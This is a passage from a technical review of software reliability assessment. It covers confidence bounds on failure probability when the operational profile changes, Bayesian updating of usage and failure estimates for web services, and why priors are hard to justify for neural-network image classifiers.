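Let cell i have operational weight pᵢ, an unknown pfd qᵢ and nᵢ tests, all passed. The probability of passing every test is ∏ᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. For 95% confidence, Bishop and Povyakalo look for the highest overall pfd among all combinations of cell pfds that give the program at least a 5% chance of passing every test.

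To simplify the search, they replace (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ with e^(−nᵢqᵢ), which is never smaller and so can only make the bound more cautious. The condition becomes

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

This works like a budget of 3. Raising the pfd of a cell uses up the budget in proportion to the number of tests there, and raises the overall pfd in proportion to the cell's operational weight. The worst case spends the whole budget on the cell with the most use per test. For confidence 1 − α, this gives

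pfd in use ≤ (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If the test and operational profiles match, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every cell and the bound is the usual three divided by the number of tests. Otherwise, that bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of operational weight to test weight. In the two-cell example, B's weight is 0.1 in testing and 0.5 in operation, so the bound rises fivefold to 0.005. Discarding tests gave the same bound because it left 600 of the 3,000 tests, or a fifth.

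The protection system at Sizewell B was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support its claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. If the test profile matches the operational profile, 5,000 passed tests give a 99% upper bound of 0.0009 on the pfd. If one kind of plant incident were twice as common in operation as in the tests, the bound would be 0.0018, and the tests would no longer support the claim.

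The bound rises most when use shifts toward rarely tested cells. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of 3,000 tests across five cells, with only six tests in the rarest cell. If use matches the test profile, the 95% bound on the probability of failure per demand is 0.0010. If the rarest cell's share of use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the exact bound is 0.040 and the simplified formula gives 0.051. The exact bound corresponds to a program that fails on 39% of demands in that cell, which would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests there.

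Extra tests, run before anyone knows the real usage profile, can limit how much the bound worsens if usage differs from what was expected. The next table shows the worst 95% bound if any one cell's share of use may be up to 10 percentage points higher than expected.

| Test plan | Total tests | Worst 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 300 more in the rarest cell | 3,300 | 0.0023 |
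| 300 more in every cell | 4,500 | 0.0010 |

The first 300 extra tests remove most of the problem. Keeping the original bound no matter which cell grows requires 50% more testing than originally planned.

When usage is less uncertain, allowing for that uncertainty can take relatively few extra tests. If a plan has 50 very rare cells, Bishop and Povyakalo note that guaranteeing at least five tests in each adds no more than 250 to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001. But five tests are enough for a cell only if it makes up no more than about 0.1% of use.

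The number of tests needed rises sharply when the assessor knows little about usage. With ten cells that could each account for up to half of all demands, 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 requires about 1,500 tests per cell, or 15,000 in total. If any cell could account for all demands, the total is about 30,000, ten times the number needed for a known profile.

Bishop and Povyakalo warn against a less cautious formula that Ehrenberger proposed in 2013, which replaces the largest pᵢ/nᵢ with the sum of pᵢ²/nᵢ. In the five-cell example with the changed profile, Ehrenberger's formula gives a bound several times too low.

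### Changes inside a cell

Miller and colleagues' adjustments and Bishop and Povyakalo's bound both assume that the tests within a cell resemble the demands it receives in use. Suppose a trip system always fails on the largest pipe breaks and handles the rest correctly. If the largest breaks make up 1% of the breaks in the tests, the pfd for that cell is 0.01. At a plant where they make up 10%, it is 0.1. If pipe breaks as a whole are as common as the testers expected, the identity still gives an error of zero and the confidence bound doesn't change.

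Splitting the cell by size of break would show the difference, but the assessor would then need a weight for each part. A split can also raise the confidence bound but cannot lower it, because some part must have at least as much use per test as the whole cell had. Pietrantuono and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the probability of every input inside a cell. They assume that usage within cells stays the same and treat only the cell weights as uncertain, though they acknowledge that such convenient assumptions may be incorrect.

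### Rescaling a bound through the program's code

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, divides the program's code instead of its inputs. His starting point is a bound for software whose engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault causes failures with probability λ per test, the chance that it survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is

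λ × (1 − λ)^T.

Testing tends to remove faults with a high λ early, and faults with a low λ seldom cause failures. The chance that a fault survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next demand is greatest when λ is 1/(T + 1), and even then it is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. A program that started testing with N faults therefore has a failure probability below N/(eT) on its next demand. For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.00044. The assessor has to estimate N from other evidence, and this estimate takes the place of a prior.

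To adapt the bound to a new profile, Bishop measures how many times each segment of code runs per test under the old and new profiles. He divides the new rate by the old one for each segment and averages the ratios, giving longer segments more weight. He then multiplies the bound by this average.

A program might have three segments of ten lines each, one that always runs and two alternative branches. If 99% of the tests take the first branch and customers use both equally, the ratios of customer use to test use are 1, about 0.5 and 50. Their average is about 17, so the bound rises 17-fold. If the tests use both branches equally, the average stays at 1 however customers divide their use between them. Bishop calls this a "fair" test profile. He doubts that perfectly fair profiles are possible for realistic programs, because of loops, subroutines and linked decisions.

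The average assumes that each fault lies in one segment, that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs. Bishop concedes that the last assumption is open to challenge, since the values that trigger a fault could become more common even if the segment runs no more often. This is the pipe-break problem within a single segment. The average can also be too optimistic if most of the faults happen to lie in a poorly tested segment. Bishop and Povyakalo's later bound, which also works for code segments, uses the largest ratio instead, so it would rise 50-fold in the three-segment example.

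Bishop tried the method on a program from an earlier experiment that calculates reactor power and decides whether to trip the reactor. He ran it for 10,000 cycles with each of three input distributions: uniform, concentrated near the centre of the input range, and concentrated near the edges. These are the factors by which the bound changes:

| Test inputs | Uniform in use | Edge-heavy in use | Centre-heavy in use | Predicted maximum for any profile |
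|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Edge-heavy | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| Centre-heavy | 115 | 346 | 1.0 | 1,059 |

Centre-heavy tests do badly because much of the program's code checks for values near the limits. These tests missed six of the 140 segments that could run. With the same program and the same two profiles, the bound rises 115-fold when centre-heavy testing precedes uniform use, but falls slightly when uniform testing precedes centre-heavy use. This asymmetry may also help to explain the conflicting sensitivity studies.

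The program had 12 known faults, and Bishop measured how often each caused failures under each distribution. He used these rates to calculate how the failure probability would change if usage switched between uniform and centre-heavy inputs after testing. It rose steeply after one switch and fell after the other, but stayed within the rescaled bounds both times. A European Space Agency program with 28 known faults gave consistent results for two profiles, with factors of 1.1 and 3.8. These results are encouraging, but two programs are limited evidence for a method with such strong assumptions, and Bishop calls for tests on a wider range of software.

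The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so the factors also show how many times more tests are needed to protect against a change of profile. For the reactor program with 12 faults, a bound of 0.001 requires about 4,400 uniform tests if usage is also uniform, and about 29,000 if the bound must hold for any profile.

Bishop suggests supplementing realistic tests with extra tests of the least-used segments, including tests of individual modules. He does not recommend replacing realistic tests with fair ones. He also suggests recording how often each segment runs in service, so that the assessor can recalculate the bound if the rates differ from those in testing.

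## Web services whose usage is unknown or changing

Miller and colleagues' adjustments require the assessor to know the new profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo's bound requires at least a limit on how much usage can change. The provider of a new web service (a program that other programs call over a network) may know neither before launch. Once the service is running, its server can log every request, so the provider can learn about usage and failures at the same time.

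Pietrantuono and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in one Bayesian estimate. They build on a short paper by Adams (1996), *Total variance approach to software reliability estimation*, which calculates confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty about the operational profile.

### One distribution for usage and one for each cell

A demand on a web service is one request. The assessor divides the possible requests into n cells and treats the weight of each cell, Pᵢ, as unknown. A Dirichlet distribution expresses belief about all the weights together. It has one positive parameter for each cell, α₁ to αₙ, and with two cells it is simply a Beta distribution for the weight of the first. If the log then shows Nᵢ requests in cell i, the update adds the counts to the parameters:

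Dirichlet(α₁, …, αₙ) becomes Dirichlet(α₁ + N₁, …, αₙ + Nₙ).

The pfd within each cell, Fᵢ, has its own Beta(aᵢ, bᵢ) distribution, which the assessor updates with the cell's rᵢ failures and Nᵢ − rᵢ successes.

An assessor with no prior opinion can set every parameter in both kinds of distribution to 1. The overall pfd is still the weighted sum F = Σ PᵢFᵢ, but the weights Pᵢ are now uncertain too.

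Updating beliefs about usage and failures separately lets the assessor use each piece of evidence only where it applies. A customer's request is evidence about both, while a tester's request is evidence only about failures, because the tester chose it.

Write A for the sum of the Dirichlet parameters and wᵢ for αᵢ/A. The moments of the weights are

mean of Pᵢ = wᵢ

variance of Pᵢ = wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) / (A + 1)

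covariance of Pᵢ and Pⱼ = −wᵢwⱼ / (A + 1).

The covariance is negative because one cell can only gain weight if others lose it. The pfd of cell i has mean mᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ) and variance vᵢ = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(aᵢ + bᵢ + 1). The mean of the overall pfd is Σ wᵢmᵢ. The full distribution of the overall pfd has no simple formula, so the assessor has to compute it numerically. The assessor can then use it to find the probability that the pfd exceeds a limit or that there are no failures in the next M requests.

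Pietrantuono and colleagues illustrate this with an invented service that has five cells and has handled 4,000 requests. Each cell starts with a uniform prior.

| Cell | Requests | Failures | Posterior mean pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 800 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 0.0025 |

Before launch, the provider expected the cells to receive 10%, 20%, 40%, 25% and 5% of requests. Those weights give a mean pfd of 0.00265, and the logged usage gives 0.00249. If customers had sent 40% of requests to cell 1 and 10% to cell 3, with the other shares as expected, the mean would have been 0.00523.

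All three figures are well above the observed failure rate of 5 in 4,000, or 0.00125. The uniform priors cause most of the difference. When the weights come from the same log, each cell contributes about (rᵢ + 1)/4,000 to the estimate, as if it had one more failure than was observed. With five failures and five cells, the estimate is therefore about 10/4,000. If the assessor had split the same requests evenly among 50 cells, the estimate would have been about 0.013, ten times the observed rate. A finer partition describes usage better but also makes the estimate depend more on the priors.

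### What the assumptions exclude

Like the adjustments for conventional software, the method assumes that usage within each cell stays the same. If customers of a language-detection service switch from news articles to two-word messages, and both fall in the same cell, the Dirichlet distribution will not reflect the switch. The Beta distribution will respond only slowly to any extra failures, because it averages them with the old record.

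The second assumption is that the cell pfds are independent, so evidence about one cell never changes the assessor's belief about another. But if two cells use the same parsing code and the first turns out to be full of faults, most engineers would become more suspicious of the second. Pietrantuono and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one with a chosen dependence between them, could represent the connection, but they know of no reliable way to estimate the strength of that dependence by watching the service run. Analysing the code might help, but customers and outside assessors often cannot see it.

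Multiplying the mean weight by the mean pfd also assumes that beliefs about usage are independent of beliefs about failures. That assumption could be wrong if customers abandon a function because it keeps failing. The log would then show light use of that cell, and the overall pfd would look better even though the function was no more reliable.

Within a cell, the Beta update treats requests as independent trials. Salako and Zhao showed how misleading this assumption can be after a long run without failures. The assumption is more reasonable for services that keep no information from one request to the next.

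### How much of the uncertainty comes from usage

Suppose a service has two cells. The Dirichlet distribution for usage is Dirichlet(90, 10), and the cell pfds have distributions Beta(1, 999) and Beta(5, 95), with means 0.001 and 0.05. The mean overall pfd is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059.

The moments also show where the uncertainty comes from. The variance of the overall pfd is the sum of three terms:

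(Σ wᵢmᵢ² − (Σ wᵢmᵢ)²) / (A + 1), which comes from uncertainty about usage

Σ wᵢ²vᵢ, which comes from uncertainty about the cell pfds

Σ (variance of Pᵢ) × vᵢ, which arises because both are uncertain at once.

The numerator of the usage term measures how much the mean cell pfds differ. If they are all equal, the term is zero, in line with the profile-error identity for conventional software. The denominator grows with the number of logged requests.

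The usage term here is 0.000216/101, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.0015. The cell pfds contribute about 0.0023, nearly all from the second cell, where the evidence is only 100 requests. The total standard deviation is less than the sum of these two because it is the square root of the summed variances. The next table keeps the mean weights at 0.9 and 0.1 and changes only the size of the usage log.

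| Usage distribution | Standard deviation from usage | Standard deviation from cell pfds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(9, 1) | 0.0044 | 0.0023 | 0.0054 |
| Dirichlet(90, 10) | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.0028 |
| Dirichlet(900, 100) | 0.0005 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |

Usage is the larger source of uncertainty with ten requests in the log, but the smaller one with 100. Starting from 100 requests, a log ten times longer reduces the total only from 0.0028 to 0.0024. Ten times as much evidence about failures in the second cell, changing Beta(5, 95) to Beta(50, 950), would reduce it to 0.0019. A provider who can do only one of these should test the second cell.

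The independence assumption affects these figures too. If the two cell pfds tended to be high or low together, their contribution could be as large as 0.0031 instead of 0.0023.

When the log is very short, the result also depends on which Dirichlet distribution the assessor chose before any requests arrived. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a set of Dirichlet distributions instead of one.

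### Uncertain usage and the chance of survival

The mean pfd is 0.0059 in every row of that table because it depends on the usage distribution only through the mean weights. Being less sure of the profile therefore widens the distribution of the pfd without changing its mean. The probability of surviving the next M requests does change, and in a surprising direction.

For a known pfd x, the survival probability (1 − x)^M is convex in x, meaning that a fall in x raises it by at least as much as an equal rise lowers it. Its average over uncertain values of x is therefore at least as high as its value at the average x, by Jensen's inequality. This holds for any given cell pfds, so replacing a known profile with an uncertain one that has the same mean cannot reduce the mean probability of survival. The replacement increases that probability if M is greater than one and the cells have different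 pfds.

The next table fixes the cell pfds at 0.001 and 0.05, so that only usage is uncertain.

| Belief about usage | Chance that pfd exceeds 0.01 | Mean chance of surviving 100 requests | Mean chance of surviving 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 90/10 | 0 | 0.553 | 0.003 |
| Dirichlet(90, 10) | 0.8% | 0.559 | 0.006 |
| Dirichlet(9, 1) | 16% | 0.600 | 0.058 |

The extra chance of survival comes from profiles in which customers hardly ever use the second cell. Profiles in which they use it far more than expected reduce the chance of survival only slightly, because the service would almost certainly fail within 1,000 requests even with the expected profile.

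Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove that if the mean pfd is q, the probability of surviving M demands lies between (1 − q)^M and 1 − q, whatever the form of the uncertainty about the pfd. The lower value applies when the assessor is certain that the pfd equals q. The upper value applies when the assessor believes that the system always fails with probability q and never fails with probability 1 − q. A mean of 0.0059 is therefore consistent with anything from a 0.3% to a 99.4% chance of surviving 1,000 demands.

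Treating the mean pfd as the true value is a useful shortcut for assessors, since it can only make the survival estimate too pessimistic. But it can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Strigini and Wright compare a system whose pfd has distribution Beta(1.1, 9.9), with mean 0.1, to one with Beta(20, 380), with mean 0.05. Over more than 32 demands, the first is more likely to survive, although its mean pfd is twice as high.

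They add that a larger variance doesn't guarantee better survival. Two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different survival probabilities. The guarantee requires that the distribution with the larger variance be formed by spreading out the other's probability while keeping the mean fixed, as happens when an uncertain profile replaces a known one.

The effect of usage uncertainty on reliability depends on the measure. Uncertainty hurts a provider who promises a pfd below 0.01, but it raises the average chance of completing the next thousand requests without failure. Strigini and Wright expect the same dilemma in licensing, where a regulator may want both low risk and predictable risk. Deleting the usage log to increase uncertainty would not improve the service, and with less data the estimated mean would probably change too.

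### When usage changes

In the five-cell example, the service then receives another 100 requests. Cell 2 would normally get about 20, but this time gets 45. Four requests fail, and the mean pfd rises from 0.0025 to 0.0034. Almost all of that rise comes from the failures, because 100 requests can barely shift a Dirichlet distribution built from 4,000. With the old weights, the new estimate would still round to 0.0034.

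The estimate's slow response is desirable if the 45 requests were a coincidence. If customers have permanently changed their usage, the estimate will take thousands of requests to catch up. Discarding the old log would make it respond at once, but would also throw away good data whenever usage had not changed.

In earlier work, *Reliability of software with an operational profile*, Özekici and Soyer (2003) used a more specific model of changing usage, in which the software moves between operations according to a random process. They assume that each fault's failure rate depends on the current operation and that programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure. Pietrantuono and colleagues assume no particular process of change and no repairs. They run several Dirichlet models side by side, each with a different length of history, and use whichever best predicts the latest batch of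 requests.

To compare two models, the assessor calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the latest counts under the first model divided by their probability under the second. If the assessor had no preference between the models beforehand, the Bayes factor equals the odds in favour of the first after seeing the data. Under a Dirichlet model, the next request falls in cell i with probability αᵢ/A, where αᵢ is the cell's parameter and A is the sum of all the parameters. To find the probability of a whole batch, the assessor multiplies the probabilities of its successive requests, adding 1 to a cell's parameter each time a request falls in it.

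For example, a model with a long history might be Dirichlet(90, 10). Another model starts from Dirichlet(1, 1) and uses only the last ten requests, which were split five and five, so it is now Dirichlet(6, 6). If the next ten requests are also split five and five, the long-history model gives this split a probability of 0.0026 and the short-history model gives it 0.18, a Bayes factor of about 70 in favour of the short history. If nine of the ten had fallen in the first cell instead, the Bayes factor would have been about 11 in favour of the long history.

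The assessor decides how many models to compare. Comparing just two, the full history and no history, takes the least computation, while comparing every possible history length after every batch takes the most. Pietrantuono and colleagues also consider blending the old and new distributions with fixed weights, but the result would no longer be a Dirichlet distribution, so the simple update could no longer be used.

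They simulated two changes with the two extreme models. At first, requests were spread evenly over five cells. They came in batches of 40, and the profile changed after 800 requests. In the milder case, the new weights were 10%, 5%, 30%, 25% and 30%, so a quarter of the requests moved to other cells. Neither model predicted consistently better before the change. Afterwards, the model without history did clearly better until about batch 150, when the two became hard to distinguish. By then, requests from before the change made up only 13% of the full history. In the more severe case, half the requests moved, the gap was much wider, and the full-history model took much longer to catch up.

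The method uses the Bayes factor only to select the usage model. It keeps the whole failure record for each cell, which is sensible if customers have changed and the program has not. When the provider releases a new version, the old failure record may no longer apply, and comparing request counts would not reveal that.

### The experiment on five web services

Pietrantuono and colleagues tested the method on five third-party text-processing web services. Renku detects languages, Sonnet splits text into words and symbols, Idyl E3 finds named entities such as people and places, Prose extracts sentences, and Verso cleans up text for other programs. The researchers used the services' documentation to divide each service's requests into four to six cells, according to whether each part of the input was valid. A request counted as a failure if it caused a server error, or if the service accepted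 an invalid input or rejected a valid one.

The researchers first ran 500 tests on each service with every cell equally likely, and set the Dirichlet parameters from the test counts, as if customers would use the service in the same way. They then generated a "true" operational profile by adding a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to each weight, setting negative weights to zero, and rescaling the rest to sum to one. This is a large change for cells that started with weights of 0.17 to 0.25. Five batches of 500 requests from the new profile represented real use. They treated the failure rate over another 10,000 requests from that profile as the true pfd.

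In a second pair of experiments, the profile changed again after the first five batches, and five more batches followed. The random numbers used for this change ranged up to 0.3 in one experiment and 0.7 in the other.

The baselines were the estimate from testing, with no update, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity by correcting a prediction with each new measurement. These are the average absolute errors in the pfd across the five services:

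| Estimate | One change of profile | Second change, up to 0.3 | Second change, up to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From testing only | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| Kalman filter | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| Bayesian update with full history | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Bayesian update with model selection | not used | 0.005 | 0.019 |

After one change, the Bayesian update reduced the average error nearly fivefold, less than the order of magnitude claimed in the paper. The updated estimate was closer to the true pfd than testing alone for all five services. For Prose, the estimate fell from 0.090 to 0.042, against a true value of 0.039. The update also gives a whole distribution, whereas the Kalman filter gives a single number. The standard deviation for Renku fell from 0.029 to 0.016, but for Idyl E3 it stayed at about 0.07, which is odd after 2,500 more requests.

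When usage changed twice, updating on the full history could make the estimate worse. For Idyl E3 in the milder experiment, the estimate from testing was wrong by 0.024, and updating it with every request increased the error to 0.042. The paper's own figures therefore contradict its discussion, which says that updating always reduced the error. Model selection reduced the error for Idyl E3 to 0.004, and its error was smaller than that of both the full history and the Kalman filter for every service in both experiments.

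The selected model's estimate was not always accurate. After the larger change, it was 0.094, more than three times Renku's true pfd of 0.029. The 2,500 new requests should have been enough to determine the weights quite accurately, so the selected model may still have included requests from before the change.

The Kalman filter is a weak baseline here. It did worse on average than no update in two of the three experiments, and for Idyl E3 it once estimated a pfd of 0.007 when the true value was 0.090. The failure rate among the live requests would have been a stronger baseline. With 2,500 independent requests, sampling error would put that rate about 0.006 away from the measured true value on average, so it would have been about as accurate as the Bayesian update after one change. After the larger second change, the rate among the last 2,500 requests would probably have been more accurate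 than model selection, provided that someone knew when the change had happened.

Separating usage from failures should help most soon after a change. Suppose the provider knows from long experience that two cells have pfds of 0.001 and 0.05, and customers begin using them equally. After 100 requests, estimating the overall pfd from the observed split gives a standard error of about 0.0025. Estimating it from the failure rate in the same requests gives a standard error of about 0.016, roughly six times as large. The experiment measured errors only after 2,500 requests, so it doesn't show how large this early advantage is in practice.

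Of the threats to validity they list, Pietrantuono and colleagues most emphasize the assumption that the cell pfds are independent, which could significantly affect predictions from limited data. They also note that the random profiles may not resemble real use of these services, that other batch sizes or amounts of change could alter how fast the estimates converge, and that a different partition could give different results. They ran each scenario once and left repeated runs and significance tests to later work. All five services are stateless, meaning they keep no data from earlier requests.

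The design also favoured the method because the researchers drew inputs at random from within each cell during both testing and simulated use. The assumption of fixed behaviour within cells was therefore guaranteed to hold in the experiment, but it could fail with real customers.

Failures were also common, with true pfds between about 0.02 and 0.29, so the data soon outweighed the uniform priors. A service with five equally used cells and a pfd of 0.001 would more likely than not pass all 500 tests. The uniform priors would then give an estimate of 0.0098, almost ten times too high, and it would take thousands of live requests to bring it down.

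## Why the usual grounds for a prior fail for image classifiers

The five web services failed so often that their records soon outweighed the uniform priors. A system that seldom fails needs a better prior, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues doubt that assessors can easily find one for an image classifier. They point out that reliability models built for traditional software ignore deep neural networks' (those with many layers) lack of robustness and the huge number of dimensions in their inputs.

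*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) repeats the claim in nearly the same words. Neither paper explains how the two features undermine a prior. Published experiments supply parts of the explanation, but how each result bears on the prior is mostly inferred.

### What a high-dimensional input changes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues write that classical statistics would need a large sample because there are so many possible images.

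For random tests this is wrong. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, give the standard formula for the variance of an accuracy estimate. If the true accuracy is θ and the tester draws n different images from a collection of N, the variance is

θ(1 − θ)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1).

The last factor is 0.98 for 200 tests from 10,000 images and 1 for infinitely many images, so moving to an infinite population raises the variance by only 2%. A run of 2,994 failure-free random tests supports a bound of 0.001 for a classifier just as it does for a reactor trip system.

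The number of input dimensions affects what an assessor can know apart from the test results. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, observe that testers of conventional programs assume that inputs exercising the same part of the code will either all fail or all succeed, so one test can stand for many inputs. A neural network has no separate branches of code for different inputs, and Guerriero and colleagues add that it is hard to find classes of inputs on which a network behaves uniformly. Cutting the input space into a grid does not help, because splitting each of the 3,072 input values into just "low" and "high" produces more than 10^924 cells.

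### A correct answer is weak evidence about similar images

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the classifier labels correctly, yet receives a different label. Robustness is the share of inputs in a small region that receive a given label, and astuteness is that share when the label is the correct one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that labels every image "dog" and is therefore perfectly robust but quite unreliable.

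Their experiments show how much a classifier's error rate on test data can differ from its error rate on nearby inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 8.5% of its test images, but on average it misclassified 24% of the variants in small regions around sampled images. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the figures were 2.4% and 11%. On a toy problem with only two input dimensions, the test error rate was higher, at 1.8% compared with 0.3%.

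Because of adversarial examples, a correct answer on one image gives an assessor little reason to trust the classifier on similar images. But these examples increase the probability of failure on demand (pfd) only in proportion to how often they occur in use. If a region receives 1% of all demands and the classifier fails on one in 1,000 of them, the region adds 0.00001 to the pfd. Tests drawn at random from the operational profile include such failures in the right proportion, so the Bayesian update remains valid. However, the assessor loses a reason to believe that the pfd is lower than the tests alone can show.

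An attacker who searches for adversarial examples makes them common among the classifier's inputs. This changes the operational profile, so an estimate from ordinary users' images no longer applies.

### Verified regions as a source of prior knowledge

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) try to base a prior on robustness. Verification tools can sometimes prove that a network gives the same label throughout a small region around an image. In the paper's example, the inputs lie on a line and every point is equally likely. If the verified regions cover 98% of the line and their labels are correct, the pfd is at most 0.02.

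The tool may be faulty, or some neighbours may really belong to another category, so the assessor attaches a confidence to the bound, say 90%. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can use a bound stated in this form.

The method is much harder to apply to images. Suppose each verified region spans a tenth of the range of every colour value. Ten such regions could cover a line, but 50,000 of them cover at most 5 × 10^−3068 of a 3,072-dimensional space. Real photographs occupy only a small part of that space, so the regions could cover a much larger share of actual use. The assessor needs the operational profile to find out how much. Dong and colleagues also note that exact verification scales poorly with network size and the number of input dimensions.

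### Known errors rule out perfection

An assessor cannot claim a probability of perfection for a classifier with even one known error on a legitimate input, though this was one of the most useful statements an assessor could make about a trip system. Li and colleagues regard some errors as expected and even, in a sense, intentional, because a network that fits its training data too closely generalises badly. They also find that a single failure is hardly any help in debugging a network, whereas a programmer can correct a faulty branch and hope that no faults remain.

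Without perfection, CBI's estimate for the next demand cannot fall below the engineering goal, and the method loses its protection against correlated tests. Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose a substitute. They split a classifier's error into three parts:

error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error.

Even the best possible classifier makes some errors, called the Bayes error, because the correct label is uncertain for some images. The approximation error arises when the chosen kind of network cannot match that classifier, and the estimation error arises when training does not find the best network of that kind. Developers can reduce the approximation and estimation errors, so an assessor might have some confidence that both are zero, just as an assessor might have some confidence that a program has no faults.

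The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and it can exceed the target error rate. Suppose people split evenly over the label of 2% of images and agree on all the others. The best possible classifier will contradict half the labels on the disputed images, so the Bayes error is 0.01. If the target is 0.001, confidence that a classifier is "perfect", in the sense that it achieves the Bayes error, would be confidence that it misses the target. Where the Bayes error is negligible, the assessor still needs evidence that training found the best network, and a good test score is not enough.

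### Fifty classifiers from one recipe

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a test score can leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on other data, and the procedure gives no reason to prefer one of them.

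They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network that other researchers had already trained on a much bigger collection, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the models on ImageNet-C, which adds synthetic corruptions to the test images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. The next table gives the mean accuracy on each test, with the standard deviation between models in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest intensity.

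| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 (0.003) | 0.723 (0.002) |
| Pixelation | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
| Motion blur | 0.100 (0.007) | 0.515 (0.008) |
| Altered contrast | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 (0.002) | 0.520 (0.005) |

The means fall because the profile changes, and the effect is large. If a tenth of a customer's images were as badly pixelated as these, the pfd of an average ResNet-50 would rise from 0.241 to 0.297.

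The standard deviation of the ResNet-50s' accuracy was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, which shows the underspecification. Accuracy on ordinary images did not indicate which models would be most accurate on corrupted ones, since every correlation between the two accuracies had a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine. They adapted a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed. The models differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A clinic could easily introduce such images by buying a new camera.

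These models date from 2020, and newer classifiers may lose less accuracy under corruption, as BiT did. But the variation between equally accurate models is a more serious problem for the prior, and BiT's larger training set did not remove it. On images with altered contrast, the BiT models varied more than the ResNet-50s.

### Replacing one version with another

The record of earlier products can support a prior for conventional software. A retrained classifier's predecessor is a weaker basis for one, because retraining can change weights throughout the network. The new version may then have regressions, which are failures on images that the old version handled correctly.

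D'Amour and colleagues measured how often two of their models gave the same image different labels, though they did not study updates. Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary images. If both models are equally accurate, the number of images only the first gets right equals the number only the second gets right, so swapping one for the other introduces new errors on at most 8% of images. The actual share is lower because both models are wrong in some disagreements. The corresponding limits are 3.2% for BiT and about 25% for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet.

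The new errors and new successes cancel out for a user whose images match the test profile, but a user whose images are mainly of the kinds the new version classifies less accurately will see a higher pfd, even though the published accuracy is the same. Zhao, Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the usual form of CBI assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes.

An assessor can still save part of the old record. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

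new pfd ≤ old pfd + probability that the versions disagree.

Measuring how often the old and new versions disagree requires no labels. If the old version's pfd is below 0.001 and the two disagree on 0.05% of operational images, the new version's pfd is below 0.0015. If they disagree on 16% of images, as two ResNet-50s did, the bound rises to 0.161, which is too loose to be useful. But the assessor can still measure the change in pfd by labelling only the images on which the versions disagree, about one in six.

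### The training process and the missing specification

IEC 61508 lists development practices for conventional software at each integrity level. Zhao, Banks and colleagues look for something comparable in neural network development. They link data collection to the Bayes error, the choice of network to the approximation error, and training to the estimation error. These links show which error each activity should reduce, but not by how much. The researchers call quantifying most of these links an open challenge, and expect assessors to need expert judgement and records of networks developed in similar ways.

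The 50 ResNet-50s suggest how much evidence such records could provide. A Beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as their failure rates on ordinary images carries as much weight as more than 80,000 test results. For pixelated images, the equivalent is about 270. Evidence from an identical process can therefore be very strong while the profile stays the same. It is still useful for a new profile if somebody has tested the related models there, but weak otherwise. These failure rates are also far above any safety target, so they do not show that related models would agree equally well at failure rates near 0.001.

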